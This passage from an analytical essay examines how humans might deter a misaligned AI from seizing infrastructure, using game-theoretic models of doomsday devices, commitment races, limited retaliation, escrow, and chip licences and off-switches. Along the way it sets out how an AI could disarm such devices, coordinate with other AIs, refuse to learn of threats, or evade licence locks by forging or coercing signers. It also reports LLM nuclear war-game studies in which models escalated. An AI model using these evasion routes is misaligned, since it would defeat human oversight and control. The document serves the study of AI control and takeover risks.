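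The AI might also wrongly believe it had disabled the device. *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, a study based on wargames, found that overconfidence in secret ways of hacking an enemy's nuclear systems encouraged more aggressive attacks on the enemy's forces. To a lesser extent, vulnerability to such hacking encouraged players to automate their own forces or delegate launch authority in advance. Humans who feared that an AI could cut them off from their device might automate it too, which would remove the people best placed to notice a mistake.

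An AI might not be able to break into the device. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* stresses how difficult it is to gain remote access to a nuclear command system and control it covertly. A device with no outside connections would be even harder to reach, although its sensors would still have to receive information from outside.

Protection that is good enough today may not last. Generous and colleagues note that the United States began building its newest class of missile submarine in 2020, expects to finish the first in 2031 and plans to use the class until late in the century. If AI greatly accelerated science, an adversary might find weaknesses in the submarines much faster than the country could replace them. Generous and colleagues doubt that modifying existing systems would be enough, and prefer to prepare many different means of attack.

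### How much survival is worth

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a formula that shows how much protecting the device matters. It describes a nuclear power that is considering a first strike. The strike costs *I* whatever happens. With probability *π* it destroys the enemy's weapons and the attacker gains a prize *V*. Otherwise the enemy retaliates and the attacker loses *D*. The attacker's expected payoff is *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*, which is positive only if the prize exceeds

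*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

For an AI, *π* is the chance of disarming the device before it fires. The table assumes that an attack has no fixed cost, and that the AI loses 100 if the attack fails and gets nothing if it holds back.

| Chance of disarming the device | Smallest prize worth attacking for |
|---|---|
| 10% | 900 |
| 50% | 100 |
| 90% | 11 |
| 99% | 1 |

Suppose an AI would lose 100 units of value if the device fired. If its chance of disarming the device rises from 10% to 90%, the smallest gain that would make an attack worthwhile falls from 900 to about 11. To restore the original deterrent without better protecting the device, humans would have to raise the AI's loss from 100 to 8,100. Making a vulnerable device more destructive is a poor substitute for making it harder to disable, and it also makes mistakes worse.

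Several devices could be harder to disarm than one. Suppose humans built ten, any one of which could impose the full loss of 100, and the AI had a 90% chance of disarming each. If its attempts were independent, it would have only a 35% chance of disarming all ten, and the smallest prize that would tempt it would rise from 11 to about 187. If the devices all had the same flaw, the AI could disarm them together, and the smallest tempting prize would stay at 11. Ten devices could also cause ten times as many accidents. If each had a 1% chance of firing by mistake in a given year, there would be a nearly 10% chance each year that at least one did.

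Having different parties control the devices could make the flaws less similar. Patell and Guest discuss a related arrangement in which a country places valuable assets with a third party, which can destroy them if the country breaks a promise. To break the promise and keep its assets, the country would have to attack its victim and the third party at the same time, which is harder than attacking the victim alone. An AI would face a similar difficulty if another country held some of the detonators, but few governments would give a foreign power the ability to black out their cities.

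### When another AI might attack first

The formula assumes that an AI can avoid the loss by leaving the device alone. Tan argues that this assumption fails in a race to deploy advanced AI. If a rival deploys a dangerous system, everyone suffers the catastrophe, including developers who waited. The size of the catastrophe therefore does not affect whether a developer prefers to move first or let its rival do so. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which developers go ahead despite expecting a loss.

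The same could happen if several AIs wanted to seize one grid. Suppose a successful seizure is worth 100 to the AI that carries it out, the chance of disarming the device is 10%, and every AI loses 100 if it fires. An AI that attacks expects 10 − 90 = −80. If it waits and a rival attacks, it has the same 90% chance of losing 100 but no chance of the prize, so it expects −90. An AI that is certain its rival will attack therefore does better to attack first. Doubling the loss would lower both figures by 90, so attacking first would still be better.

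With these numbers, the AI should attack only if it thinks there is at least an 89% chance that its rival will attack if it doesn't. Tan's model concerns a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other is accelerating. AIs that could watch or restrain one another might never think an attack that likely. But if they did, even a well-protected device might fail to deter them.

### Those who would want the device to fire

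People who wanted a blackout could set off the device by faking an AI attack or recruiting an insider. For an extremist group, either might be much easier than attacking hundreds of sites.

Andrew Futter, who studies cyber threats to nuclear weapons, quotes similar worries from a commission on nuclear risk. The commission asked whether states or other groups could provoke an overreaction by making early-warning networks report attacks that weren't happening. It also asked whether an insider might help hackers reach the launch circuits. These questions aren't evidence that anyone could do either. But a fully automatic device would lack the people who, in nuclear systems, might spot a fake warning.

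Different intruders would have different motives for setting off the device. A hostile state could use it to cripple an enemy and let an AI take the blame. A rival AI with its own power supply could fake a competitor's seizure of the grid so that the device would ruin the competitor. An extremist might want the destruction itself. Making the threat more terrible to deter an AI would make the device more attractive to all of them. The players in RAND's exercise worried that other states would exploit the confusion, and asked for ways to deter them.

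Requiring several people to act together to fire the device would reduce the risk from insiders, but it would also make the device easier for an AI to block. Suppose 1,000 people held switches, any one of which could fire the device, and each year one person in 10,000 was willing to do so for bad reasons. The chance that somebody would fire it is about 9.5% a year. If five people had to act together, that risk would almost disappear, unless an extremist group recruited five of them. But the AI would have to stop fewer people as the number required rose. It would have to stop 996 of the 1,000 if firing took five people, but only 501 if it took 500.

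### Commitments that cannot adapt

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what could go wrong when many AI systems interact, warns about commitments that are too rigid. A machine with the power to carry out a threat might act on a false alarm, or it might enforce a threat that was a mistake in the first place. The survey gives Perimeter as an example and calls the system automated, though Perimeter's designers left the final decision to duty officers.

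Another of its examples shows that a human check can fail. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an automated American missile-defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system but decided to trust it. Officers guarding a grid device might do the same, particularly if an AI had cut their other sources of information. Hammond and colleagues still want humans involved in high-stakes decisions, but they accept that this does not guarantee control.

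They also warn that one commitment in a network can trigger others. Suppose several neighbouring countries each rigged their own grid to fail after an AI takeover. If one device fired by mistake, the sudden blackout might register as a takeover on sensors across the border and trigger the next device. Countries could reduce this risk by setting their devices to ignore such blackouts, but an AI that knew about this exception could start its takeover by causing such a blackout.

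## Whether an AI would give in to a threat

Even a device that no AI could disarm would fail to deter an AI with a policy of never giving in to threats. People make threats because they expect them to work, so they have little reason to threaten a target they know will never yield. Under such a policy, though, the AI would sometimes suffer harm it could easily have avoided by giving in.

### Refusing to pay a blackmailer

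*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives an example of a self-destructive threat backed by a small doomsday device. A blackmailer knows something that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1 million, unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once she starts the program, she can't stop it. She doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and her predictions are always right.

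Both standard theories of rational choice recommend paying. Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects, and evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Once the program is running, losing $1,000 is better than losing $1 million by either standard. The blackmailer knows this, so she can safely blackmail anyone who follows either theory.

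Yudkowsky and Soares think victims should instead compare what would happen if their way of making decisions led them to pay or to refuse, because the blackmailer's prediction also depends on it. Victims who would pay lose $1,000, while she never contacts those who would refuse. They therefore think victims should refuse, even if the program is already running.

The argument for refusing still holds if the blackmailer makes rare mistakes about who will pay. If she wrongly expects payment 0.09% of the time, people who refuse lose $900 on average, which is less than the $1,000 they would lose by paying. If she is wrong more than 0.1% of the time, refusing costs more than paying, and Yudkowsky and Soares would recommend paying.

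Refusing after the program has started seems as odd as retaliating after deterrence has failed, and Lewis's reply to Gauthier applies here too. An agent may benefit from being the sort that refuses, even if it has no good reason to refuse once the demand has arrived. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that they know of no fair problem in which their theory does worse than its rivals. They call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on what agents do, not on how they reach their decisions.

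An AI could commit to refusing threats without settling this dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that even followers of the standard theories would pay for a way to bind themselves beforehand to refuse. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) suggests that an AI could do this by publicly changing its own goals so that giving in to blackmail would be very bad by its own standards.

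### Machines built before the AI

A policy of refusing to give in to threats protects an AI only if humans can foresee the refusal and would change their plans because of it. In the earlier game of theft with a doomsday machine, the AI gets 40 from trade and 100 from unpunished theft. If humans know that the AI will steal even if they build the machine, they won't build it, because it would only add to their losses. Because they predicted the AI's behavior correctly, the humans have no deterrent, and the AI gets 100 instead of 40.

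But humans might misjudge the AI and build the machine anyway, or they might have finished it before the AI existed. The 40% threshold from the earlier game then applies, so the AI does better to trade if it thinks the machine is more than 40% likely to be there whatever its policy. An AI that followed Yudkowsky and Soares would therefore trade if it knew that the machine was already in place and would have been there whatever its policy.

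Their theory treats the existence of such a machine as a fact that the agent's decision can't change. They contrast a predictor, whose behaviour depends on what an agent would decide, with a medical condition that causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Defying an old machine wouldn't make it disappear, just as giving up smoking wouldn't remove the condition.

The machine's builders must have expected some AIs to yield to it. An AI could argue that if it were the sort to refuse, the builders would have foreseen this and not built the machine. This argument seems weak, because the builders probably couldn't have accurately predicted the decisions of an AI that nobody had yet trained.

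Humans might therefore do better to build the machine before finding out whether the AI would yield to it, but that would be risky. With the same payoffs, they get 50 if the AI yields, −400 if it doesn't, and −100 if they never build the machine. They should build it only if they are more than two-thirds sure that the AI will yield.

Developers could test the AI. In the blackmail dilemma from Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), which Yudkowsky and Soares later used, a researcher has the source code of a share-trading AI and can predict how it will react. Developers can already run copies of a model and threaten them in simulations. If a misaligned AI showed that it would defy every threat, its developers might retrain or delete it. If it hid its defiance, they might build the machine, because a policy they didn't know about couldn't deter them, just as the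 Soviets' secret machine in *Dr. Strangelove* couldn't deter an attack.

### Whether defending one's own property is extortion

An AI might refuse to give in to extortion but still give in to other threats, such as a court's threat to fine it. It would then have to decide what counts as extortion. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* notes that blackmail is hard to define, and that an AI might want to refuse blackmailers while still being able to bribe some enemies into becoming allies.

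One possible test for extortion is who owns the thing at stake. Extortionists demand something that belongs to the victim. Humans who threaten to wreck their own grid are only asking the AI to leave it alone, so by this test their threat isn't extortion.

Another test is whether the threatener would still carry out the harmful act if doing so could not influence the target. The blackmailer would never publish the secret if she expected the victim to refuse, and humans would never wire their own grid with explosives if they expected the AI to ignore them, so the two threats are alike by this test. The argument for refusal relies on this test and doesn't depend on who owns the money, so it would apply equally if the victim had stolen the $1,000 from the blackmailer.

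An AI that applied the second test strictly would be at odds with most criminal law. Governments pay to imprison thieves because they hope to discourage theft, even though imprisonment rarely gets the goods back. An AI that earned its living by trade would benefit from those laws, since they would protect its earnings too. This gives it some reason to make an exception for threats that only protect what people already own.

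A more powerful AI might not need that protection and might see no reason to start from present ownership. It could start instead from what each side would get in a war, as Goldstein's bargaining model does. Humans who could not hold the grid by force would then seem to the AI to be demanding concessions in return for not destroying it, so each side could sincerely believe that it was resisting extortion.

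### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this kind of disagreement could end in disaster. In his account, agents who care only about the consequences of their actions will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will give in to credible threats themselves unless they have a reputation to protect. Each therefore wants to commit itself before the other does.

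The standard example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. The table gives invented payoffs for a dispute over resources, with the humans' payoff first in each cell.

| | AI gives way | AI stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans give way** | 50, 50 | 20, 80 |
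| **Humans stand firm** | 80, 20 | −100, −100 |

If the AI has visibly committed to standing firm, humans get 20 by giving in and −100 by resisting, so they give in. If humans commit first, the AI gives in and humans get 80.

Humans and the AI may both bind themselves if neither can see whether the other already has. Suppose a side that hasn't bound itself always gives way. Binding is then the better choice for either side if it thinks there is less than a 20% chance that the other has already done so. If each puts the chance at 10%, both bind themselves and lose 100. Either could have avoided this by waiting to find out, but it might then have had to settle for 20.

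In Kokotajlo's own example, two AIs each resolve to punish bullies but define bullying differently. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. That solution, which Mohseni also uses, maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other AI uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

These rules can give different answers. Suppose an AI could use all of a piece of land, while humans could use at most half. The Nash rule gives each side half. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives the AI two-thirds of the land and humans one-third, because each then has two-thirds of the most it could use. If the AI had committed to fighting for two-thirds and humans to fighting for half, they would go to war even though each was asking only for what it considered fair.

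In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may not foresee this kind of disaster, because the pressure to commit early pushes them to act before they have thought enough. They may be less wise when they commit than they later become. He also considers the objection that people seldom ruin themselves this way. He answers that an AI could make a drastic commitment just by altering its code, might find it easier than a person would to prove that commitment, and might have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. He isn't certain that the problem is a big one, and his argument shows how such a disaster could happen but gives little idea of how likely it is.

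### Who could bind first

Humans can commit first in time, by passing laws and wiring power stations to carry out a threat before a dangerous AI exists. Kokotajlo stresses that what matters is what each side knows about the other when it commits. An AI trained on human writing would probably have read about those laws before it could commit to anything, so it would be committing second in this sense too.

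The advantage humans get from committing first may not last. Governments can repeal laws and disarm devices, and the AI can take this into account. The AI could also choose its policy as though it had never learned of the humans' commitments, which decision theorists call being "updateless". Kokotajlo compares this to making a whole set of commitments at once. Humans would then gain nothing by committing first, unless they had built something that would punish the AI regardless.

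An AI might prove its commitments by showing its code. The 2026 forum post *A high-level model of AI bargaining* develops a game theory idea in which each player chooses a program that can take the other's into account. In one example, a program demands everything if it can prove that the other program would eventually accept. Otherwise it insists on at least half and fights if it can't get that. It would take everything from an opponent that always gave way, but would presumably settle for half against a copy of itself. Conditional commitments like this may let AIs avoid both making rigid demands and surrendering to whoever commits first.

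Humans can't offer a readable program of their own, and they would have trouble checking the AI's. A modern AI's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, and a person can learn little by looking at them. Humans would also need to know that the code they were shown was the code actually controlling the AI. The post mentions that interpretability tools, which help researchers understand what happens inside a model, might make commitments verifiable. Until such tools are good enough, an AI might convince another AI that it would never yield but fail to convince humans, who would keep their device armed.

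This could matter a lot if several AIs acted together. Each could bind itself to defy the humans on the condition that all the others bound themselves too, so none would risk defying them alone. Humans might then be unable to frighten the most vulnerable AI into leaving the group, because it could no longer leave.

The post also considers an AI that blocks information about the other side's commitments until it has made its own. The other side then has no reason to rush to commit, but it may block information too. The AI would be like Schelling's target who cannot receive messages, except that it chooses not to receive them. This would defeat a human threat that depended on the AI hearing about it.

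The damage might be limited if neither side's commitment were all-or-nothing. A commenter on *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* imagines that each side insists on 51% of a resource. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a point for every point its own final share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, so they waste only 6% of the resource. The post originally aimed for a more complete solution, but it reported a potentially fatal flaw in April 2025 and now aims only to stop small overlaps between demands from becoming disasters. A device that wrecks a whole grid at once couldn't match its damage to the size of the overlap.

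### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

The closest experimental evidence comes from war games in which AI models play the leaders of nuclear-armed states. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues reported that all five models in an early test escalated to some degree, and that models used nuclear weapons in rare cases.

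In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) looked more closely at how models respond to threats. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games with a total of 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. On every turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced what they intended to do, and were free to lie.

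Threats usually failed:

| What one side did | Times | Opponent de-escalated next |
|---|---|---|
| Made an explicit conditional threat | 285 | 27% |
| Took a nuclear-level action, including alerts and warnings | 268 | 25% |
| Took an action at or above the level of limited nuclear use | 28 | 14% |

After the other 73% of conditional threats, opponents stayed at the same level or escalated. Payne's main text gives 18% instead of 14% for the last row, but both figures are low. When models did de-escalate, they only became less violent. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, if only a symbolic one.

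Whether a model had a record of carrying out its threats made little difference to its opponent's immediate response. GPT-5.2 made 241 conditional threats and often did less than it had announced, while Claude made 34 and tended to carry them out. Opponents de-escalated after 27% of GPT-5.2's threats and 29% of Claude's. When Claude played itself, both sides considered each other highly credible, yet the game reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. Payne concludes that credibility can encourage aggression as well as deter it, though the match between the two Claudes was only one game.

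Deadlines had a larger effect. Nine games were open-ended, apart from a 40-turn limit, and twelve had a deadline the players knew about. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of eight with deadlines. It used nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. On the last turn of one game, it wrote in its reasoning that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Claude did worse with deadlines, winning only two of six such games against other models after winning all six of its open-ended ones.

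Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different stories, and that in some of them the players' government would fall or an enemy was about to strike, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. Either effect would fit the earlier argument that a target with nothing left to lose is hard to deter. If the result carried over to real AIs, telling a misaligned AI when its developers would shut it down might make it less responsive to threats as that date approached.

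### Criticisms and later tests

The scoring in Payne's game is a good reason not to conclude that these models are naturally stubborn. The side that chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so a model that gave in to a threat moved closer to losing. The 27% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them.

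A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticises the accidents that Payne built into the game. Whenever a player chose a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with a more aggressive one. This happened 46 times in the 21 games. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars began this way, after GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme. Payne reports this too, but the post objects that some of his results count the accidents as the models' own behaviour.

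*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game with a very different outcome. AI players led two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, in a border dispute. The players avoided war when they set their own aims, even after League and Dawson gave Red extra tactical nuclear weapons. But they used nuclear weapons when Red was told to settle the dispute on its own terms.

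League and Dawson suspect that the objective matters more than the model's disposition. Others, including Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, blame training data full of Cold War writing about coercion. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and accept that they can't tell which explanation is right. They also let players describe their own moves, whereas Payne had players choose from a menu. If the objective does matter more, that is discouraging for deterrence, because a misaligned AI would resemble the Red that had a goal to achieve.

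In a much larger test, models rarely chose to use nuclear weapons. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time but nuclear threats 8% to 22% of the time. Adding sentences that said the country's survival was at risk and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike increased nuclear choices significantly for only three models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. That is far less than the change Payne saw in GPT-5.2 under deadlines. However, each question was separate, so no model faced an opponent's response to its choice.

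The same test casts doubt on whether these models have a consistent policy towards threats. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of the escalation prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Refusing to give in protects an agent only if others can predict that it will refuse. If a thousand copies of such a model faced the same threat, some might yield while others defied it, and humans who had tested one copy could easily be wrong about the rest.

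Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that nobody should use war games involving language models to inform policy without an auditable case that doing so is safe. In open-ended games, a model may determine both what a player attempts and what happens as a result, so some of the escalation may come from the model's role as referee. Matlin thinks the proper use of such games for now is to look for failures in AI systems that might influence real decisions.

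These games show that models can reason about credibility, bluff and exploit an opponent's reputation. They are much weaker evidence of how an AI would respond if it had something to lose. The models lost nothing when their imaginary countries were destroyed, and they got their goals from the instructions. This might have made them more reckless than an AI protecting its own data centres, or more restrained than an AI that badly wanted what it was trying to take.

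A better test of whether a model would give in to a threat would let it earn points by trading and lose them if its opponent carried out the threat. Researchers could compare games with and without the threat, and vary whether the opponent could still back down. Even if a model gave up points in such a game, it might not give up a power grid that it needed for its own plans.

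## Smaller threats, withheld output and offers of trade

Humans might be able to deter an AI without threatening catastrophe. In the game of theft and sanctions, they carry out a sanction only if it harms them less than leaving the theft unpunished, so an AI has more reason to believe a threat of a small penalty than one of a continent-wide blackout. A small penalty also harms the AI less, but it can still deter theft if humans can repeat it, or if the AI gains so much from honest trade that it has little to gain from stealing.

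### Limited retaliation

Brinkmanship can make a nuclear threat believable without promising certain ruin, because the target fears that events will escalate out of control. Powell (1989), in *Nuclear Deterrence and the Strategy of Limited Retaliation*, models another approach, in which a state deliberately inflicts limited damage to make its threat of further punishment more credible. Powell (2009), in *The strategy of limited retaliation*, points out that both approaches rely on options between doing too much and doing too little.

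The target can learn from that choice how determined the other side is. Suppose an AI has seized a substation, and humans respond by cutting power to its data centres for a day. Beforehand, the AI thought there was a 20% chance that humans were determined enough to keep making such cuts until it gave the substation back. Determined humans would make every cut, while less determined ones would have a 25% chance of making each cut. After one cut, the AI should raise its estimate to 50%, and after a second to 80%.

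A cut in output shows the AI that humans are resolved only if it hurts them a little. If it didn't, humans with little resolve would make the same cut, and the AI couldn't use it to predict what they would do next.

Cuts to power or computing suit this strategy because engineers can reverse them. An AI that gives in gets its electricity back the next day, and humans still have a working grid that they can threaten to cut again. Small cuts also work better than widespread destruction against an AI that takes a little at a time. If the AI takes 10 units and a day's cut loses humans 4, the cut is worth making as long as it has at least a 40% chance of getting the 10 units back. States in Powell's model also tend to prefer smaller, less destructive options.

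A post on Arms Control Wonk (2010), a blog about weapons policy, objects that military planners have to turn such ideas into operational plans, and that plans for a limited nuclear war are the hardest to believe. The objection is weaker for power cuts, which utilities already know how to make and reverse. The greater danger is that the AI would adapt, since the first cut would show it which data centres lacked generators and it might install them by the third. It could also retaliate by cutting off power to a city, and humans might tire of the exchange before the AI did.

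### Producing less

Humans could also reduce what an AI would gain by robbing them. Thompson models an AI that is too powerful to punish and has only one chance to take what it wants, perhaps because many AIs have a weak claim on the same resources. He bases the model on the economist Peter Leeson's study of banditry in west central Africa shortly before colonial rule.

Humans move first, choosing to produce either a surplus of zinc or only as much as they need. The AI then steals the zinc, trades for it or ignores the humans. If there is no surplus, the AI can still trade by paying in advance for zinc that humans promise to make later. Thompson ranks the payoffs but gives no figures, so the numbers below are invented to fit his ranking.

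| What humans produce | What the AI does | AI's payoff | Humans' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A surplus | Steals it | 100 | −100 |
| A surplus | Buys it | 40 | 50 |
| A surplus | Ignores humans | 30 | 40 |
| Only what they need | Steals it | 5 | −20 |
| Only what they need | Ignores humans | 30 | 10 |
| Only what they need | Pays in advance for more | 40, after a delay | 50 |

If humans produce a surplus, the AI steals it. If they don't, stealing is hardly worth the effort, so the AI chooses between ignoring them and paying in advance. Let *β* be the value the AI places on a unit it receives after the delay, compared with a unit now. Paying in advance is worth 40*β* and ignoring humans is worth 30, so the AI pays if *β* is at least 30/40, or 0.75. If *β* is lower, the AI ignores humans and they stay poor. In general, the AI pays if *β* is at least its payoff from ignoring humans divided by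 its payoff from trade.

The threat to produce less is believable, unlike the threat to wreck the grid, because nobody has to harm themselves after a theft. Humans produce less beforehand because they expect at least 10 from producing only what they need and −100 from producing more.

The humans also have a reason to keep their promise once the AI has paid, since the AI can take what little they have if they break it. But Thompson gives humans the same payoff of 50 for making the zinc as for receiving the advance, so he leaves out the cost of the work. If making the zinc cost them more than the AI could take in revenge, they would keep the advance and make nothing, and an AI that foresaw this wouldn't pay.

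Having several AIs could cause a similar problem, because a rival might steal the zinc before delivery. Suppose *β* is 0.9, so that paying in advance is worth 36 to the AI. A 20% chance of theft lowers that value to about 29, and the AI then does better to ignore the humans.

A larger problem is that humans can withhold only what they haven't yet made. The power stations, mines and chip factories already exist, and an AI can take them regardless of what people produce next. It could also force people to work. Thompson replies that an AI which enslaved people would feed them, treat their illnesses and avoid torture if this made them more productive. That would give people some protection against cruelty, but they could no longer choose what to withhold.

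The model fails altogether once the AI needs nothing that humans make. As the AI gets better at producing its own zinc, its payoff from ignoring humans rises. When that payoff reaches 39, *β* must be at least 0.975, and at 40 no delay is acceptable. Thompson answers that a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to steal, and that humans might bribe it to avoid harming them accidentally, for example through pollution. But it is hard to see what humans could offer an AI that has no use for anything they own.

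People can also withhold their output by leaving. In another of Thompson's models, rival AIs each dominate their own area, and people whose local AI steals everything move to an area where the AI takes less. If the local AI is patient enough, it takes only part of what they produce so that they stay. The threat to leave is credible because people would be better off elsewhere if the local AI took everything. But the threat fails if the AIs agree to take equally, and leaving doesn't protect assets that people can't move, such as power stations.

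### Deposits, sanctions and licences that lapse

Automatic degradation relies on sensors to detect an attack and trigger the penalty. Humans could instead arrange for the AI to lose something unless someone acts to prevent it.

One way is escrow, in which an independent third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps a promise. Thompson lists the loss of a bond among the sanctions humans might impose on an AI. For instance, an AI that earned money by designing drugs could leave a year's income with a bank and get it back only if the bank released it. A mistake would cost the AI its deposit, which the bank could later repay, but would not cut power to any hospital. The main harm to humans would be that other AIs would trust them less.

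Patell and Guest discuss escrow as a way for the United States to reassure its rivals. They point out that a country could wait until it got its deposit back and then attack, so they suggest depositing something the owner can keep using, which the holder never has to return. A country could keep many of its AI chips abroad and run them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the country broke its word. An AI could do the same with chips it had bought.

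A deposit would also deter less as its owner grew richer. An AI that could replace its chips in a month would lose only a month's use of them. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI wouldn't make more plentiful, such as historical artefacts. An AI might not care about artefacts, so increasing the deposit seems more promising.

The "snapback" procedure for United Nations sanctions on Iran reversed the usual default in a different way, by restoring the sanctions 30 days after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to prevent it. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Iran's friends on the Council could not stop the sanctions alone. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, and the sanctions formally returned that September, but Russia and China refused to recognise them.

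Governments could similarly agree to suspend an AI's right to buy electricity and computing if any of them reported a seizure, unless they all voted to let the purchases continue. The AI would then find it hard to escape the penalty by winning over one government, but mistaken suspensions would be more common. If each of five governments had a 2% yearly chance of making a false report, the chance that at least one did would be almost 10%. That would be far too high for a doomsday machine but might be tolerable for a suspension that governments could lift the following week. The Iranian case suggests that enforcement would be the weak point, because an AI that had lost its suppliers in five countries could buy from a sixth.

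The arrangement closest to a dead man's switch is a licence that AI chips need to run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a version in which a cryptographic key unlocks a chip for a set amount of computing, after which the chip shuts down or slows until its operator gets a new key. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that an authority approve or refuse each renewal, which would let governments pause AI development even after the chips were in use.

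The idea is fairly practical. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) notes that some commercial hardware already uses licences of this kind. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) estimates that existing chips with certain common security features could support a basic version within a year, through an update to their built-in software. Attackers might be able to break it, but they could need expensive equipment and would struggle to do so reliably on thousands of chips.

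A licence would give an AI a reason to keep the people who renew it alive and free to act, because its chips would stop if it killed them or cut them off. But the AI could forge their signatures or threaten them. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) suggests requiring several independent parties to approve the use of a chip. The table shows the effect with five parties, if each has a 5% chance of failing to sign in time and the AI has a 30% chance of obtaining each signature by force or fraud.

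| Signatures needed | Chance that the licence lapses by mistake | Chance that the AI obtains enough signatures |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 23% | 0.2% |
| 4 of 5 | 2% | 3% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 16% |

A mistaken lapse would stop everything that ran on the chips, including any hospital or bank systems, until the parties issued new keys. Slowing the chips by mistake would do less harm, and either mistake would be much easier to put right than an explosion.

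An AI could try to make its licence last longer while it looked for a way to break the lock. Because these licences cover an amount of work instead of a period of time, a chip with enough left for 30 days at full speed could run for 60 days at half speed. The AI could also avoid needing a licence by moving to chips without locks, or by making its own if it had a chip factory. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes building thousands of small locks into each chip, which would be harder to defeat than a software update, but new hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and even longer to replace the chips people already own.

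Even if an AI couldn't break the lock on its chips, the people who sign its keys could choose to give it new ones. An AI that had taken over the grid could offer to turn a city's lights back on in return for new keys. The signers would have more reason to refuse than people deciding whether to blow up a power station, because refusing would stop the AI as well as punish it. They might still give in if they thought the AI would find other chips anyway.

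All of these arrangements are easier to set up before they are needed. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) urge governments to start building the ability to halt dangerous AI development now, even if they don't yet agree that they should use it. Mohseni similarly recommends binding AI to future terms while humans can still stop the move to more capable and independent systems. If humans wait, they will have to negotiate those terms with a stronger AI.

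### What the AI gets for holding back

A threat such as Schelling's "one more step and I shoot" must come with an assurance that the target will be safe if it holds back. Defense Priorities also includes this assurance in its account of deterrence.

A better reward for restraint also allows a less believable threat to work. In the earlier game with a ruinous sanction, trade was worth 40 to the AI, and deterring the AI took more than a 40% chance of punishment. If trade were worth 70, a chance above 20% would be enough. If trade were worth only 10 because the AI expected humans to shut it down soon, the chance would have to exceed 60%.

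Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that current law gives AIs almost no such assurance. An AI is the property of the company that made it, and a company will want to replace a system that shares 40% of its goals with one that shares 80%. An AI that already expects to be switched off has little more to fear from punishment.

Salib and Goldstein doubt that promising not to switch an AI off would work. In their basic model, humans and AIs each get a payoff of 1,000 if they attack each other and 3,000 if neither attacks. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer peace to mutual attack.

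Suppose humans can gain 5,000 from a one-sided attack that puts them in control of AIs, but the law lets the AIs keep 1,500 of it. AIs would prefer this to the 1,000 they would get by fighting, and humans would prefer the remaining 3,500 to the 3,000 they get by leaving AIs alone. But if a one-sided attack yields only 3,999, no such law can work, because giving AIs the 1,000 they need leaves humans with 2,999, which is less than they get by leaving AIs alone. Every protection also leaves humans with less, so AIs would have reason to expect humans to withdraw it later, especially if humans feared that AIs were growing stronger.

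Salib and Goldstein instead propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations already can. A court can enforce a contract to supply computing in return for a vaccine, but a treaty between humans and AIs not to fight would be unenforceable because a successful attack might leave no courts. Property rights would stop anyone from confiscating what an AI had earned. Without the right to sue, humans could destroy an AI whenever they liked, which would make their offers more like threats.

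In the model, each contract is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 contracts each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking. Because humans also benefit from the contracts, they have a selfish reason to respect the AIs' rights, which makes their assurance that they will do so more believable than a promise of mercy.

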